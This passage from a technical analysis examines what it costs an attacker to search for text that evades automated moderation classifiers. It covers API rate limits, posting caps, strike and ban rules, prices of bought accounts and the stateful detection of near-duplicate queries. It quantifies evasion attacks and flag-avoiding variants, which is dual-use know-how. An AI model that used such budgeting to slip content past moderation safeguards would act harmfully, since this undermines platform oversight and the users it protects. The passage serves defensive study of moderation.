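| Tier 4 | 2,000 | no cap | 250,000 | 51 seconds |
| Tier 5 | 5,000 | no cap | 500,000 | 26 seconds |

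A real search would not reach the speeds in the last two rows, because the attacker often needs one answer before choosing the next query. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective API answered in about a tenth of a second. At that speed, 733 queries sent one after another take about 73 seconds, however high the rate limit is.

Honest customers also hit the token cap. In *Rate limits for omni-moderation based on tier?*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer describes paying $50 to reach Tier 2. This removed the daily cap of 10,000 requests, but the errors continued because of the cap of 20,000 tokens per minute. Resending a refused request doesn't help, since OpenAI counts failed requests towards the limit.

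These figures may be out of date. By 5 December 2026, OpenAI had replaced the numbered paid tiers with three called Build, Launch and Grow, and customers look up their own limits in their account settings. In *Moderation API always returns 429*, a forum thread from no later than August 2026, a user without prepaid credit had a limit of 5,000 tokens per minute, half the figure in the May table. Even a one-word request failed, and another user replied that the service works only after a customer has bought some credit. If so, starting to use the service costs money even though each query is free.

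### Limits and prices elsewhere

As of December 2025, Microsoft's hosted service, Azure AI Content Safety, allowed 5 requests per second on its free tier and 1,000 per ten seconds on its standard tier, according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* On the standard tier, all 733 queries fit into one ten-second period.

The free tier also has a monthly cap, which matters more. As of 20 November 2026, Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety pricing* listed 5,000 text records a month for free customers, after which the service stops. At 5 requests per second, that allowance lasts less than 17 minutes. A record holds up to 1,000 characters, so a 215-word review of about 1,300 characters counts as two. If Microsoft counts records the same way on both tiers, the monthly allowance covers three 733-query searches on texts of that length, or a hundred 50-query searches on 20-word texts.

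Google Cloud limited customers of its Natural Language service, which includes text moderation, to 600 requests per minute and 800,000 per day as of 30 August 2026. A customer sending 600 requests a minute would reach the daily cap in a little over 22 hours. Google Cloud also charges by length. Its *Cloud Natural Language pricing*, as of 14 August 2026, set the unit for moderation at 100 characters, with the first 50,000 units each month free. A 215-word review uses 13 units per query, so the free units cover five searches of 733 queries, or 500 searches of 50 queries on short reviews.

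Amazon sets no fixed rate limit for real-time requests to Comprehend, its text-analysis service. As of 24 August 2026, the service used "dynamic throttling", according to Amazon Web Services' *Guidelines and quotas*, gradually accepting more requests when it had spare capacity. An attacker therefore can't predict how long a search will take, though it could go faster when the service is quiet.

A cap on requests can also allow more queries when each request can contain several texts. According to AWS, one request to Comprehend's toxicity detector can contain up to ten short texts, each of which gets its own score. Ranking the words of a 43-word comment therefore takes 43 queries but only five requests. Batching saves fewer requests in the replacement step, because the attacker has to see the results for one word before moving on to the next.

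None of these providers designed its limits to stop a search for evasive text. OpenAI says its limits are meant to prevent abuse such as flooding the API, share access fairly and manage server load. A service that moderates a busy forum has to accept thousands of texts an hour, and 733 more make little difference to any of those aims. Providers also have a commercial reason to raise their limits. In 2025, AWS raised the caps on a filter for AI applications so that customers could handle more traffic (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits*).

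### The closure of Perspective API

Perspective API's default limit was an average of one query per second, which is strict for a hosted service but still allows 733 queries in about 12 minutes. Jigsaw used to raise the limit for customers who asked. It stopped handling these requests in February 2026 and will shut the service down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

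The closure will end searches on Perspective and make the results of earlier searches less useful. Forums that relied on Perspective must switch to another classifier, which may flag wordings that Perspective let through. Jigsaw offers no direct help with the move, so sites will probably choose different replacements. An attacker who used one free API to test texts for many sites may then need to test each text on several services.

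### Posting caps

Platforms limit posts far more tightly than hosted services limit requests. As of 29 July 2026, X allowed accounts that don't pay for verification 50 original posts and 200 replies a day, including any sent through its API. X splits these daily limits into smaller half-hourly limits but doesn't state their size, so an attacker may be unable to send all 50 posts at once.

X still allowed 2,400 posts a day on 5 May 2026, as heise online's *X* reported. It then lowered the cap without an announcement, according to Engadget's *X accounts are limited to 50 posts and 200 replies a day*. Sending 733 posts would have taken a little over seven hours at the old limit but takes almost 15 days at the new one. X's help page still mentions 2,400 as well, so the limit for paying accounts is unclear.

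X also charges for posting through its API. As of 6 July 2026, the price was $0.015 per post, or $0.20 if the post contained a link. Submitting 733 versions of a text would cost about $11 without a link and about $147 with one. The price could therefore matter more to a spammer spreading a link than to someone who only wants to post a comment.

Threads, Meta's text-based network, allowed each profile 250 posts through the API, 1,000 replies and 100 deletions in any 24 hours, according to Meta's *Overview* as of 26 August 2026. The deletion cap slows down an attacker who doesn't want test posts to stay visible, because they can delete only 100 a day of those that Threads leaves up. Test posts that Threads removes don't need deleting.

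Bluesky is far more permissive. As of 10 January 2026, Bluesky's *Rate Limits* gave each account 5,000 points an hour and 35,000 a day. Creating a record, such as a post or a like, uses three points, which allows 1,666 records an hour and 11,666 a day. Deleting one takes another point, so an attacker who removes every test can run 1,250 an hour. Bluesky set these limits to hold back spam bots without affecting any human user. A 733-post search for evasive text is a lot of posting for a person, but it fits within the hourly limit.

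Other platforms publish less. For Reddit, the available figures come from undated guides by companies that make scheduling tools. Blog2Social's *Reddit* says nobody can determine the exact limit, but an account with low karma (the points earned from other users' votes) can post about once every ten minutes. Later for Reddit's *All About Ratelimits* recommends waiting 15 minutes between posts when in doubt, which comes to 96 a day. It also lists earlier removals by a community's moderators as a possible influence on an account's limit there. If so, each removal during a search on Reddit lengthens the wait for the next test.

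Facebook tells users that it limits how often they can post or comment "in a given amount of time", but gives no number. Mark quotes the message in *We limit how often you can post, comment or do other things*, on Meta's developer forum. According to Publer, a scheduling company, most social networks set no explicit daily limit on posts. An attacker on such a platform discovers the limit by reaching it, possibly halfway through a search.

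The limits for software can differ from those for people using an app. Blotato, also a scheduling company, gives 2026 figures for several APIs, including 100 posts a day for Instagram and 6 requests per minute for TikTok, but notes that a limit of 50 appears in part of Instagram's documentation. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, allows 300 requests per five minutes, according to Czuryszkiewicz (2026), which averages one per second, the same rate as Perspective.

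### Stricter limits for new accounts

Some sites let new accounts post less, because spammers often post heavily as soon as they sign up. The blogging service Write.as allowed free accounts three posts on the first day, five a day for the rest of the first month and 15 a day after that, according to a reply in the thread *Daily post limit on Free accounts?*. On the discussion forum for CommonMark, a text-formatting standard, new users could write up to 20 replies and start up to 10 topics in their first 24 hours, according to a user in the thread *Daily post limit*. Both threads are undated, and the limits may have changed.

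Under the Write.as rules, an attacker with a new account would need 11 days to make the first 50 posts, while one with an older account would need four days. An attacker who replaces a banned account with a new one therefore loses more time than the ban itself takes. The limits also affect honest newcomers, such as the CommonMark user who had to wait 11 hours to post a reply they had already written.

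### From queries to days

The table converts four query counts into time for an attacker who uses one account, spaces the queries evenly and gets each answer immediately.

| Where the attacker sends the queries | 50 queries | 400 queries | 733 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 600 a minute (August 2026) | 5 seconds | 40 seconds | 73 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Azure free tier, 5 a second (December 2025) | 10 seconds | 80 seconds | 2.4 minutes | 17 minutes |
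| Perspective API, 1 a second (closes after December 2026) | 50 seconds | 7 minutes | 12 minutes | 83 minutes |
| OpenAI free tier, 215-word texts (May 2026) | 1.5 minutes | 12 minutes | 21 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Bluesky, 1,666 posts an hour (January 2026) | 2 minutes | 14 minutes | 26 minutes | 3 hours |
| Threads, 250 posts a day (August 2026) | 5 hours | 1.6 days | 2.9 days | 20 days |
| X, 200 replies a day (July 2026) | 6 hours | 2 days | 3.7 days | 25 days |
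| Reddit, 1 post every 10 minutes (undated) | 8 hours | 2.8 days | 5.1 days | 35 days |
| X, 50 posts a day (July 2026) | 1 day | 8 days | 15 days | 100 days |
| Write.as, new account (undated) | 11 days | 47 days | 69 days | 354 days |

A daily cap also works as a burst allowance if the platform lets the attacker use it all at once. If X had no half-hourly limits, the attacker could send the first 50 posts immediately, and 733 posts would take (733 − 50) / 50 = 13.7 days instead of 14.7.

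API limits only slow a search. Even 5,000 queries on one text take less than an afternoon on any of the hosted services in the table, and a program can send them unattended. A posting cap can stop a search, because it can stretch the work over weeks or months, and by then many texts are no longer worth posting. A comment that gives away the ending of a new crime novel is most damaging in the week the book comes out, and a cap of 50 posts a day allows only 350 attempts in that week.

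But caps of this size stop only the longer searches. The figure of 733 queries comes from a method that needs scores, which a platform doesn't show. LBA, which needs only verdicts, succeeded on 91% of short film reviews with 50 queries each, and on 78% of news items with 100. On X, these searches would take one or two days. Long texts need more queries but often don't fit in a post. Threads, for instance, allows 500 characters, or about 80 words.

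Each cap also applies per account, so an attacker with 15 accounts could submit 733 posts on X in a day. However, the attacker would have to obtain the accounts and keep all of them in use while the platform flags most of their posts.

### Slow verdicts

The table leaves out the time that a platform takes to decide. If each verdict arrives after a delay *d*, and the attacker has to wait for results *R* times during the search, the total becomes roughly

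time = Q / r + R × d

*R* depends on the method. An attacker who ranks words by deleting them can submit all the shortened texts together and wait once. In LBA, each query depends on the previous verdict, so *R* equals *Q*.

On Bluesky, Singh and colleagues measured a median delay of 7.1 seconds for the label "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". A search of 400 queries, each dependent on the previous result, would spend 47 minutes waiting for labels at the shorter delay and more than nine years at the longer one. Bluesky's generous posting cap would not shorten the longer search. Testing many texts in each round would be faster, but even the twelve rounds used in EvoHarmBench would take 101 days at the longer delay. These are underestimates, because half of all labels take longer than the median.

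Slow review leaves rude replies up for more than a week. A platform could instead remove violations quickly but delay telling the author. This would slow a search only if the author couldn't see the removal from another account.

### Wrong verdicts

An attacker who doesn't want to wait can count a post as a success if it is still up after an hour, but some of these verdicts will be wrong. Inconsistent reviewers also make verdicts less reliable, since one may remove a comment that another would leave up.

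The usual remedy is to submit the same text several times and go with the majority. Suppose that each verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong and that the errors are independent. With five repeats, the majority is wrong only if at least three verdicts are, and the chance of that is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

or about 6%. Three repeats would leave an error of 10% and seven an error of 3%. In a search of 50 queries, repeating each one five times reduces the expected number of wrong verdicts from ten to about three, but it takes 250 posts. On X that means five days instead of one.

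The attacker can save some of these posts by stopping as soon as three verdicts agree. This gives the same answer as five repeats but takes 3.6 posts on average. Information theory gives a similar figure. When half of all texts would pass, a reliable verdict provides one bit and a verdict that is wrong 20% of the time provides 0.28 bits, so the minimum number of queries rises by a factor of 3.6.

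Repeating a query is useless when the errors aren't independent. A classifier with fixed parameters normally gives the same text the same score every time, so any mistake will recur in every repeat. The platform may also remove later copies as duplicates, in which case the attacker learns about the spam filter rather than the wording.

One type of error can also be much more common than the other. On Bluesky, the default moderation service caught only 22% of harmful posts. If every copy of a violating text had an independent 22% chance of getting caught, an attacker would have to post 13 copies before the chance of them all staying up by luck fell below 5%. A single removal would be much stronger evidence, as long as the service seldom flags harmless posts. An attacker therefore needs many posts to confirm that a rewording works against a service that misses most violations, but has little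 need of a rewording there.

### Reduced visibility

A platform can also show a post to fewer people without telling the author, which users often call shadow banning. The post looks normal from the author's own account, so checking whether it is still up won't reveal the restriction, no matter how often the check is repeated.

The attacker then has to rely on indirect signs such as view counts. Suppose the forum member's comments usually get between 5 and 40 views, and the forum halves the audience of any comment it flags. A comment with 12 views could be an unflagged one that few people saw or a flagged one that would otherwise have had 24. The member would need to post the same wording many times and compare averages, and the time of day or the popularity of the discussion could still distort the result.

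Hiding the verdict also harms honest users. If the platform mistakenly halves the readership of a harmless comment, the commenter doesn't know there is anything to appeal and can't learn which rule they supposedly broke.

### Updates during a search

The longer a search takes, the more likely the classifier is to change before the search ends. If a platform updates its classifier at random times, once every 30 days on average, a 12-minute search has a 99.97% chance of finishing before the next update. The chance falls to 61% for a 15-day search and to less than 4% for a 100-day search.

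An update can change a large share of verdicts. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on an older version. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues cite a test in which researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

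After such a change, an attacker may have to rank the words again, and the evasive texts found so far may no longer pass. In the Perspective test, about 98% of the changed verdicts went from toxic to non-toxic, so an attacker who submitted a new wording just after the update could also have credited the wording for passing when the original text would have passed too.

Some hosted services remove this problem. OpenAI lets customers choose a fixed version of its moderation model, so results stay the same until they switch. According to OpenAI, the version on offer in June 2026 still dated from September 2024. Customers need this stability because they set their own thresholds, but it also gives attackers an unchanging model to attack. On a platform, neither users nor attackers can choose the version.

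### The duty to give reasons

European law limits how far a platform can hide its moderation decisions from users. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which include social networks and forums, to send users a statement of reasons when restricting their content for being illegal or against the service's rules. The duty covers demotion as well as removal, so a platform can't legally shadow-ban a post in the EU for breaking its rules without telling the author. The duty applies from the moment the restriction begins, if the service has the user's electronic contact details.

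The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or rule that the content broke, and how the user can challenge the decision. Where relevant, it must also indicate whether the service used automation to find the content or decide about it. An honest user can use this information to correct a post or appeal a mistake.

A statement of reasons gives the same information to someone testing rewordings. It confirms that a post was flagged, which could eliminate all the repeated posts needed to detect a demotion from view counts. It also reveals which rule the text broke, so the attacker knows which part to reword. If the decision was automated, the attacker learns that it came from a classifier and not from a reviewer who understood the sentence.

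The statement doesn't have to include a score or a threshold, so the attacker is still limited to decision-based methods. The attacker also gets no statement about a post that stays up, whether it passed or the service hasn't checked it yet. The duty makes negative verdicts clearer, but it doesn't speed up slow verdicts or correct a service that misses most violations.

The law doesn't require a platform to give reasons for removing deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as a spammer's thousand advertisements. The platform still has to give reasons to someone whose 50 versions of the same comment about the gardener are removed.

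## Flagged posts, strikes and account bans

A platform that removes 50 versions of the gardener comment may also record violations against the account that posted them. The number of queries therefore understates the burden of searching on a platform, because a rejected post can harm the attacker much more than an accepted one.

### A formula for unequal costs

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed counting flagged queries separately:

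cost = (total queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × penalty)

The base cost is what every query uses up, such as a fee or part of a posting cap. The penalty is the extra cost of a flagged query. It depends only on the classifier's verdict, so it applies to a harmless post flagged by mistake but not to a text that successfully evades the classifier.

For the crime forum comment, ranking the eight words by deletion took eight queries, and the classifier flagged all of them. The first two stages of the search from verdicts found an evasive text in nine queries, and the forum flagged only four of them. With a base cost of 1 per query and a penalty of 100 per flagged query, the ranking costs 8 + 800 = 808 and the search from verdicts costs 9 + 400 = 409.

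### Flagged queries in attacks on images

Debenedetti and colleagues tested attacks in which the attacker sees only an image classifier's verdict. Their main test used ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Since most of these pictures break no rule, the researchers treated each picture's own category as the forbidden one. In an attack on a photo of a beagle, for example, a query counted as flagged if the classifier still labelled the image "beagle".

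In existing attacks, between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged. Shares near 50% are expected when a search is designed to use few queries, because a verdict gives the most information when half the queries pass. Using fewer queries therefore partly conflicts with avoiding flags.

An attack can have a larger share of its queries flagged than another attack but fewer flagged in total. With the same limit on how much any pixel could change, an attack called RayS needed 328 queries, of which 244 (74%) were flagged, while HopSkipJump needed 3,591, of which 1,789 (50%) were flagged.

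The researchers also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had rated as unsafe. RayS took 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. Their version of RayS, modified to avoid flags, took 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. The altered pictures were noticeably different from the originals.

To convert these figures into accounts, Debenedetti and colleagues assumed a platform where an account is used up after seven violations. Rounded up, the original attack would use 25 accounts (172 / 7) and the modified one 12 (79 / 7). The detector imposed no such penalty, so these are estimates for the same search on a platform that does.

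### The price of avoiding flags

Which attack costs less depends on the penalty for a flagged query. With no penalty, the original costs less because it uses 86 fewer queries. The modified version makes 93 fewer flagged queries, so it costs less once the penalty is roughly as large as the base cost of a query. If the penalty is 1,000 times the base cost, the original's total is about 172,000 times the base cost and the modified version's is about 79,000 times.

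Other attacks need far more extra queries for each flag they avoid. The table is based on Debenedetti and colleagues' ImageNet results. RayS limits the change to any single pixel, while the other two limit the overall change to the picture, so their totals aren't directly comparable with RayS's.

| Attack | Flagged queries: original / modified | Unflagged queries: original / modified | Extra unflagged queries per flag avoided |
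|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 244 / 103 | 84 / 287 | 1.4 |
| Opt | 4,975 / 686 | 4,756 / 1.7 million | about 390 |
| HopSkipJump | 953 / 611 | 799 / 1.1 million | about 3,300 |

A less extreme modification of RayS reduced both flagged and unflagged queries, to about 138 and 77. A similar compromise for Opt cut flagged queries to about 1,200 with only 22,000 unflagged ones, but that is still more flagged queries than the original HopSkipJump needed.

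Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. They reasoned that a Facebook user could upload 1,000 photos to one album and a Twitter user could post 2,400 times a day, but either platform would probably act against an account after 5 to 10 violations. They also assumed that new accounts are the main cost of an attack and that an attack should take no more than a few days. The Twitter violation limit is a guess because Twitter didn't publish one.

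X's lower posting cap changes this estimate. The old cap allowed 7,200 posts over three days, or 720 to 1,440 for each violation an account could survive. A cap of 50 original posts a day allows only 15 to 30 per violation. At that ratio the modified RayS would still be worthwhile, but making 3,300 unflagged posts to avoid one flag would not. A low posting cap also makes strikes more effective, because it limits how many harmless-looking posts an attacker can use to avoid them.

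In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) object that attacks designed only to avoid flags ignore the number of unflagged queries. They describe a case with a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If each account can have 10 violations before it is banned, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. If the attacker opens a new account whenever the old one reaches a daily cap of 2,400 posts, the unflagged queries require about 400 accounts. With a cap of 50 posts, they would require 20,000 accounts, or almost 55 years of posting from one account.

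Salmani and colleagues therefore adjust the search to the ratio between the two costs instead of minimising either number alone. In some settings, this reduced the total cost by up to 40% compared with earlier methods. One step of the search finds where the verdict changes between two images. When a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one, this step costs about 2.5 times as much with ordinary halving as with their method. These results also come from attacks on images.

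### From images to text

The share of flagged queries in image attacks gives a first estimate for text. If 50% to 84% of TextFooler's 733 queries for a long film review were flagged, the search would produce 367 to 616 violations. At seven violations per account, it would use up about 52 to 88 accounts. Each account would reach its violation limit after 8 to 14 posts, well before X's cap of 50 posts a day.

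But TextFooler probably has a much higher share of flagged queries, because its search stops at the first version that passes, so the classifier flags almost every query before the last. Debenedetti and colleagues make the same point about score-based attacks in general. With 732 flagged queries, the search would use up about 105 accounts.

The LBA attack gives a more realistic figure for a platform because it doesn't need scores. On short film reviews, about 71% of the texts it submitted were flagged. At that rate, a budget of 50 queries would produce about 36 violations, or five accounts at seven violations each. Only about 60% of these searches produced a usable evasive text, so each usable text would take about eight accounts.

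These estimates use a share measured on text instead of the image-based one, but it still comes from a film-review classifier. They also assume that the platform checks every post, that every flag counts as a violation and that an account becomes useless after its seventh violation. Platforms' rules differ from all three assumptions.

### Strike rules on large platforms

Most large platforms impose harsher penalties for repeated violations. The table lists the standard rules and omits severe violations, which can lead to an immediate account ban.

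| Platform | What happens as violations accumulate | When strikes expire |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | A warning at one strike and limits on some features at two to six. Posting blocks of 1 day at seven strikes, 3 days at eight, 7 days at nine and 30 days at ten or more. Meta disables the account if violations continue. | After 1 year |
| Instagram | Limits on live broadcasts, then a permanent ban if violations continue | After 1 year |
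| YouTube | A warning, then a week of restrictions, then two weeks without posting. A third strike within 90 days may end the channel. | After 90 days |
| TikTok | Limits that depend on the rule and the feature, and a ban for a high total | After 90 days |
| X | Suspension for repeated violations, with no published number | Not stated |

The accounts calculation uses seven violations because Facebook blocks an account from posting for one day at that point, according to Meta's *Restricting accounts*. An attacker could wait out each block and continue with the same account, but the blocks soon become very long. If each of LBA's 36 flagged posts earned a strike and Meta never disabled the account, the blocks before the last post would add up to 791 days. Waiting for old strikes to expire wouldn't help much, because at one strike every 30 days the account would still have more than ten from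 the past year.

Meta's pages give different strike thresholds for its longest block, which lasts 30 days. *Restricting accounts* gives the threshold as ten strikes, while *Disabling accounts* says that users may receive a 30-day block or lose their account after five. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised this contradiction in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026).

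The same decision suggests that some accounts survive far more than seven violations. Meta had restricted one Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers ten times, including seven 30-day restrictions. The account was still only approaching the threshold for automatic disabling when Meta permanently disabled it for severe threats against a journalist. The restrictions had blocked live broadcasts but not posts. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations, so a searcher who never broadcasts might lose nothing until the permanent ban.

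Not every flagged post earns a strike, either. Meta's *Counting strikes* says that the decision depends on the content's severity, its context and when the user posted it. Meta may also count several posts as one violation if it removes them together without notifying the user each time. Slow moderation could therefore reduce the number of strikes an attacker receives during a search, but lengthen the wait for each verdict.

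On YouTube, where the rules also cover comments, the first violation usually brings only a warning and the next three bring strikes. If each channel lasts for four violations, LBA's 36 flagged queries would use up nine channels. The warning can expire only if the user completes a training session, and each strike can expire only after 90 days. An attacker who waits for the penalties to expire would need fewer channels, but the search would take much longer.

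X's *Our range of enforcement options* describes less predictable penalties. X may reduce a post's visibility, require the author to remove it before posting again, or put the whole account in read-only mode. It can also lock an account until its owner confirms a phone number or email address. A single penalty value cannot represent all these outcomes, since they range from a label on one post, which barely hinders the attacker, to permanent suspension, which takes away the whole account.

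For severe violations, an attacker could lose nearly one account per flagged query. TikTok (2023), for example, permanently bans users the first time they promote or threaten violence. If every flagged query led to a ban, the 50-query LBA search would use up about 36 accounts instead of five.

An attacker also can't count on each new account lasting as long as the first. Meta disables accounts created to get around its restrictions, and X forbids permanently suspended users from opening new accounts. In the Oversight Board case, Meta disabled other accounts linked to the same person. If a platform connects the accounts used in a search, for instance because their posts are similar, it can remove several before they reach the usual number of strikes.

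### Suspensions under European law

Article 23 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms to suspend users who "frequently provide manifestly illegal content". The suspension must last for a reasonable period, and the platform must first give a warning.

This duty covers fewer cases than the platforms' own strike systems. A comment that gives away the ending of a crime novel can break a forum's rules, but it isn't illegal, so posting 50 versions would not trigger Article 23. The law also doesn't set how many violations lead to a suspension or how many days it lasts. One platform could suspend a user for a week after a single warning, another could tolerate more violations, and both could argue that their policies are reasonable.

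A successful appeal can make a search easier by removing a strike. But Article 23 also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones. Someone who appeals every flagged test post may therefore lose access to the complaints system, while an honest user can still challenge an occasional mistake.

### The price of replacement accounts

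If strikes lead to account bans, the penalty depends on the price of replacement accounts. Many platforms check that a new account belongs to a real person by sending a code to a phone number, but people can buy these verifications. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks daily verification prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

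A verification cost an average of $0.08 for Meta and $0.10 for X or Instagram over the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's authors, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

Existing accounts with a history and followers are much more expensive. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 accounts listed for sale and found median asking prices of $298 for Instagram and $755 for TikTok, though buyers may have paid less.

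The next table multiplies the number of accounts in each search by three of these prices. It assumes seven violations per account.

| Search | Accounts | At $0.10, average verification for X or Instagram | At $4.93, average verification in Japan | At $298, median listed Instagram account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 queries, 71% flagged | 5 | $0.50 | $25 | $1,490 |
| 733 queries, 50% flagged | 52 | $5.20 | $256 | $15,500 |
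| 733 queries, 84% flagged | 88 | $8.80 | $434 | $26,200 |
| 733 queries, all but the last flagged | 105 | $10.50 | $518 | $31,300 |

A new account would be enough for most test posts, since a classifier that uses only the text gives the same result whoever submits it. The price of an established account matters more if the platform restricts new users or considers an account's history.

The lowest figures exclude several costs. Verification is only one step in opening an account, and it doesn't always work. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and more than 90% with another. If an attacker paid the average US price of $0.26 for every attempt and 21% succeeded, each verified account would cost $1.24, and the 52 to 88 accounts would cost between $64 and $109. Failed registrations can also lead a platform to ban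 the attacker's IP address.

Even with these additions, money alone is a weak deterrent for someone who expects to profit from an evasive text. Posting fees can also bring the costs of flagged and unflagged queries closer together than Debenedetti and colleagues assumed. Posting through X's API costs 1.5 cents whether or not the post is flagged. If a $0.10 account lasts for seven violations, each flagged post adds about 1.4 cents in account costs, so it would cost only about twice as much as an unflagged one. The relative difference is larger for someone who posts for free or has to spend time setting up each account.

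That time may be the more important constraint. New accounts often have stricter posting limits, and using many at once gives the platform more chances to link them. But platforms still miss many fraudulent accounts. In the study of accounts for sale, they had acted on only 19.7% of those the researchers identified.

Governments can affect the price too. Verifications for use in Japan cost about 49 times as much as those in the UK, which the Cambridge researchers attribute to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. In April 2025 the UK passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of phone cards that supply many of these verifications. A national measure has limited effect on platforms such as Facebook, however, because an attacker can often buy verifications where they are cheapest and use the accounts to post about events in another country.

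### Why moderation APIs don't punish bad text

None of these penalties applies when the attacker tests a text through a hosted moderation service, because customers are expected to send such a service text that breaks rules. A forum that checks every comment before publishing it sends the provider all of its users' violations, and the provider cannot assume that the forum's owner wrote them. If the provider suspended customers for flagged queries, it would cut off the forums that need moderation most.

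The provider also has little reason to charge more for a flagged query, because it takes about as much computing as any other. The commercial image detector that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked charged the same for every query. With equal prices, the penalty for flagged queries in their formula is zero, so only the total number of queries matters.

The 732 flagged queries in a TextFooler search could use up about 105 accounts on a platform but would cause no strikes on an API. All five commercial moderation services audited by Hartmann and colleagues returned confidence scores, although Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that a security system would. An attacker can therefore make mistakes on an API without penalty and also get detailed feedback.

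If the attacker then posts only the final text and the platform's own classifier still flags it, the attacker gets one strike instead of hundreds. Strikes therefore protect a platform best when outsiders can't query its classifier anywhere else.

A provider could penalize customers for repeatedly submitting slight variations of one text, regardless of its content. This would target adversarial searches without punishing ordinary forums.

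### What mistaken bans cost

A platform could make a search harder by banning accounts after fewer strikes, but classifiers also flag harmless posts. Suppose someone posts ten times a day and the classifier wrongly flags one post in a thousand. That person would average 3.65 mistaken strikes a year. If the mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, the person has about an 8% chance of receiving at least seven within the year.

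Raising the limit to 14 strikes would reduce that chance to about 3 in 100,000. It would also halve the number of accounts a search uses up, from 52–88 to 26–44 in the 733-query example. Replacement accounts are cheap, so the higher limit would save the attacker only a few dollars while sparing nearly all of these users a mistaken ban.

Mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. Someone who often writes about a subject the classifier handles badly may receive repeated wrong strikes, while most users receive none. The average error rate can therefore look acceptable even when a small group faces a high risk of losing their accounts.

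YouTube's figures suggest that few ordinary users come close to a ban. YouTube reported in *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* that 98% of users never broke its rules and that 94% of those who received a first strike never received a second. At those rates, at most about 0.12% of users would receive two strikes. A person testing dozens of flagged comments would stand out from nearly everyone else, so a platform can catch a long search without setting a very low limit.

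Meta moved towards higher limits in 2023. In Meta's *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System* (2023), the Oversight Board welcomed the change as more proportionate. Gizmodo reported that Monika Bickert, then Facebook's vice president of content policy, said Meta was acting partly because "we know we don't always get it right". Meta has also introduced training that lets some users remove a strike. According to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education*, the company's surveys suggested that many users had broken a rule without knowing about it.

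Complaints about mistaken bans have continued. The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on its 2026 case, largely from users who didn't understand why Meta was disabling their accounts or believed the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Others said that strangers had taken over their accounts, or that they couldn't appeal. The comments illustrate the harm a mistaken ban can do, but they can't be used to estimate how common mistakes are, because people who chose to comment aren't a representative sample.

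The Board suggested that Instagram could temporarily put accounts in read-only mode instead of moving from limits on live broadcasts straight to a permanent ban. A temporary block would still slow an attacker's search, because they would have to wait or find another account. It would do much less damage than a permanent ban to someone Meta had flagged by mistake.

An attacker loses very little by replacing a test account with a new one that has no followers. But many of the people who wrote to the Board had lost friends, customers and business contacts, and described harm to their income or mental health. Some had opened new accounts, which Meta then disabled for evading the original ban.

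## Recognising a search from its pattern of queries

A hosted moderation service can't punish customers for sending text that breaks rules, but it can look for the near-copies that a search produces. Researchers call this stateful detection because the service keeps a record (a state) of earlier queries and compares each new query with them. An ordinary classifier is stateless, so it classifies each text separately.

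### One sentence, one word at a time

Suppose the crime forum receives these five comments in one afternoon.

| Comment | Words shared with comment 1 |
|---|---|
| 1. Finished it yesterday and the gardener did it | – |
| 2. Finished it yesterday and the landscaper did it | 7 of 8 |
| 3. Finished it today and the gardener did it | 7 of 8 |
| 4. Loved the first half but the ending dragged | 1 of 8 |
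| 5. Completed it yesterday and the gardener did it | 7 of 8 |

Comments 1, 2, 3 and 5 stand out as a group because people who write independently rarely produce sentences that differ by a single word. None of these comments looks suspicious alone.

To find such groups, a detector converts each comment into a form that is quick to compare, such as a list of numbers or a set of short codes. It compares each new comment with the stored ones, and if too many are close, it rejects the comment or bans the account. If the forum acts when a comment shares at least six of eight words with three earlier ones, comment 5 triggers the rule because it shares seven words with comment 1 and six each with comments 2 and 3.

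### Monitoring each account

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner built an early detector of this kind for images. They trained a neural network to turn each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. For every query, the detector finds the 50 closest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the service bans the account and clears its record of queries. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

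In tests of two existing attacks, one took an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, and the other took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both triggered one detection for every 51 queries, the highest rate possible, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag the next one. Even the stealthiest disguised attack that reached the same goal triggered an average of 97 detections per success.

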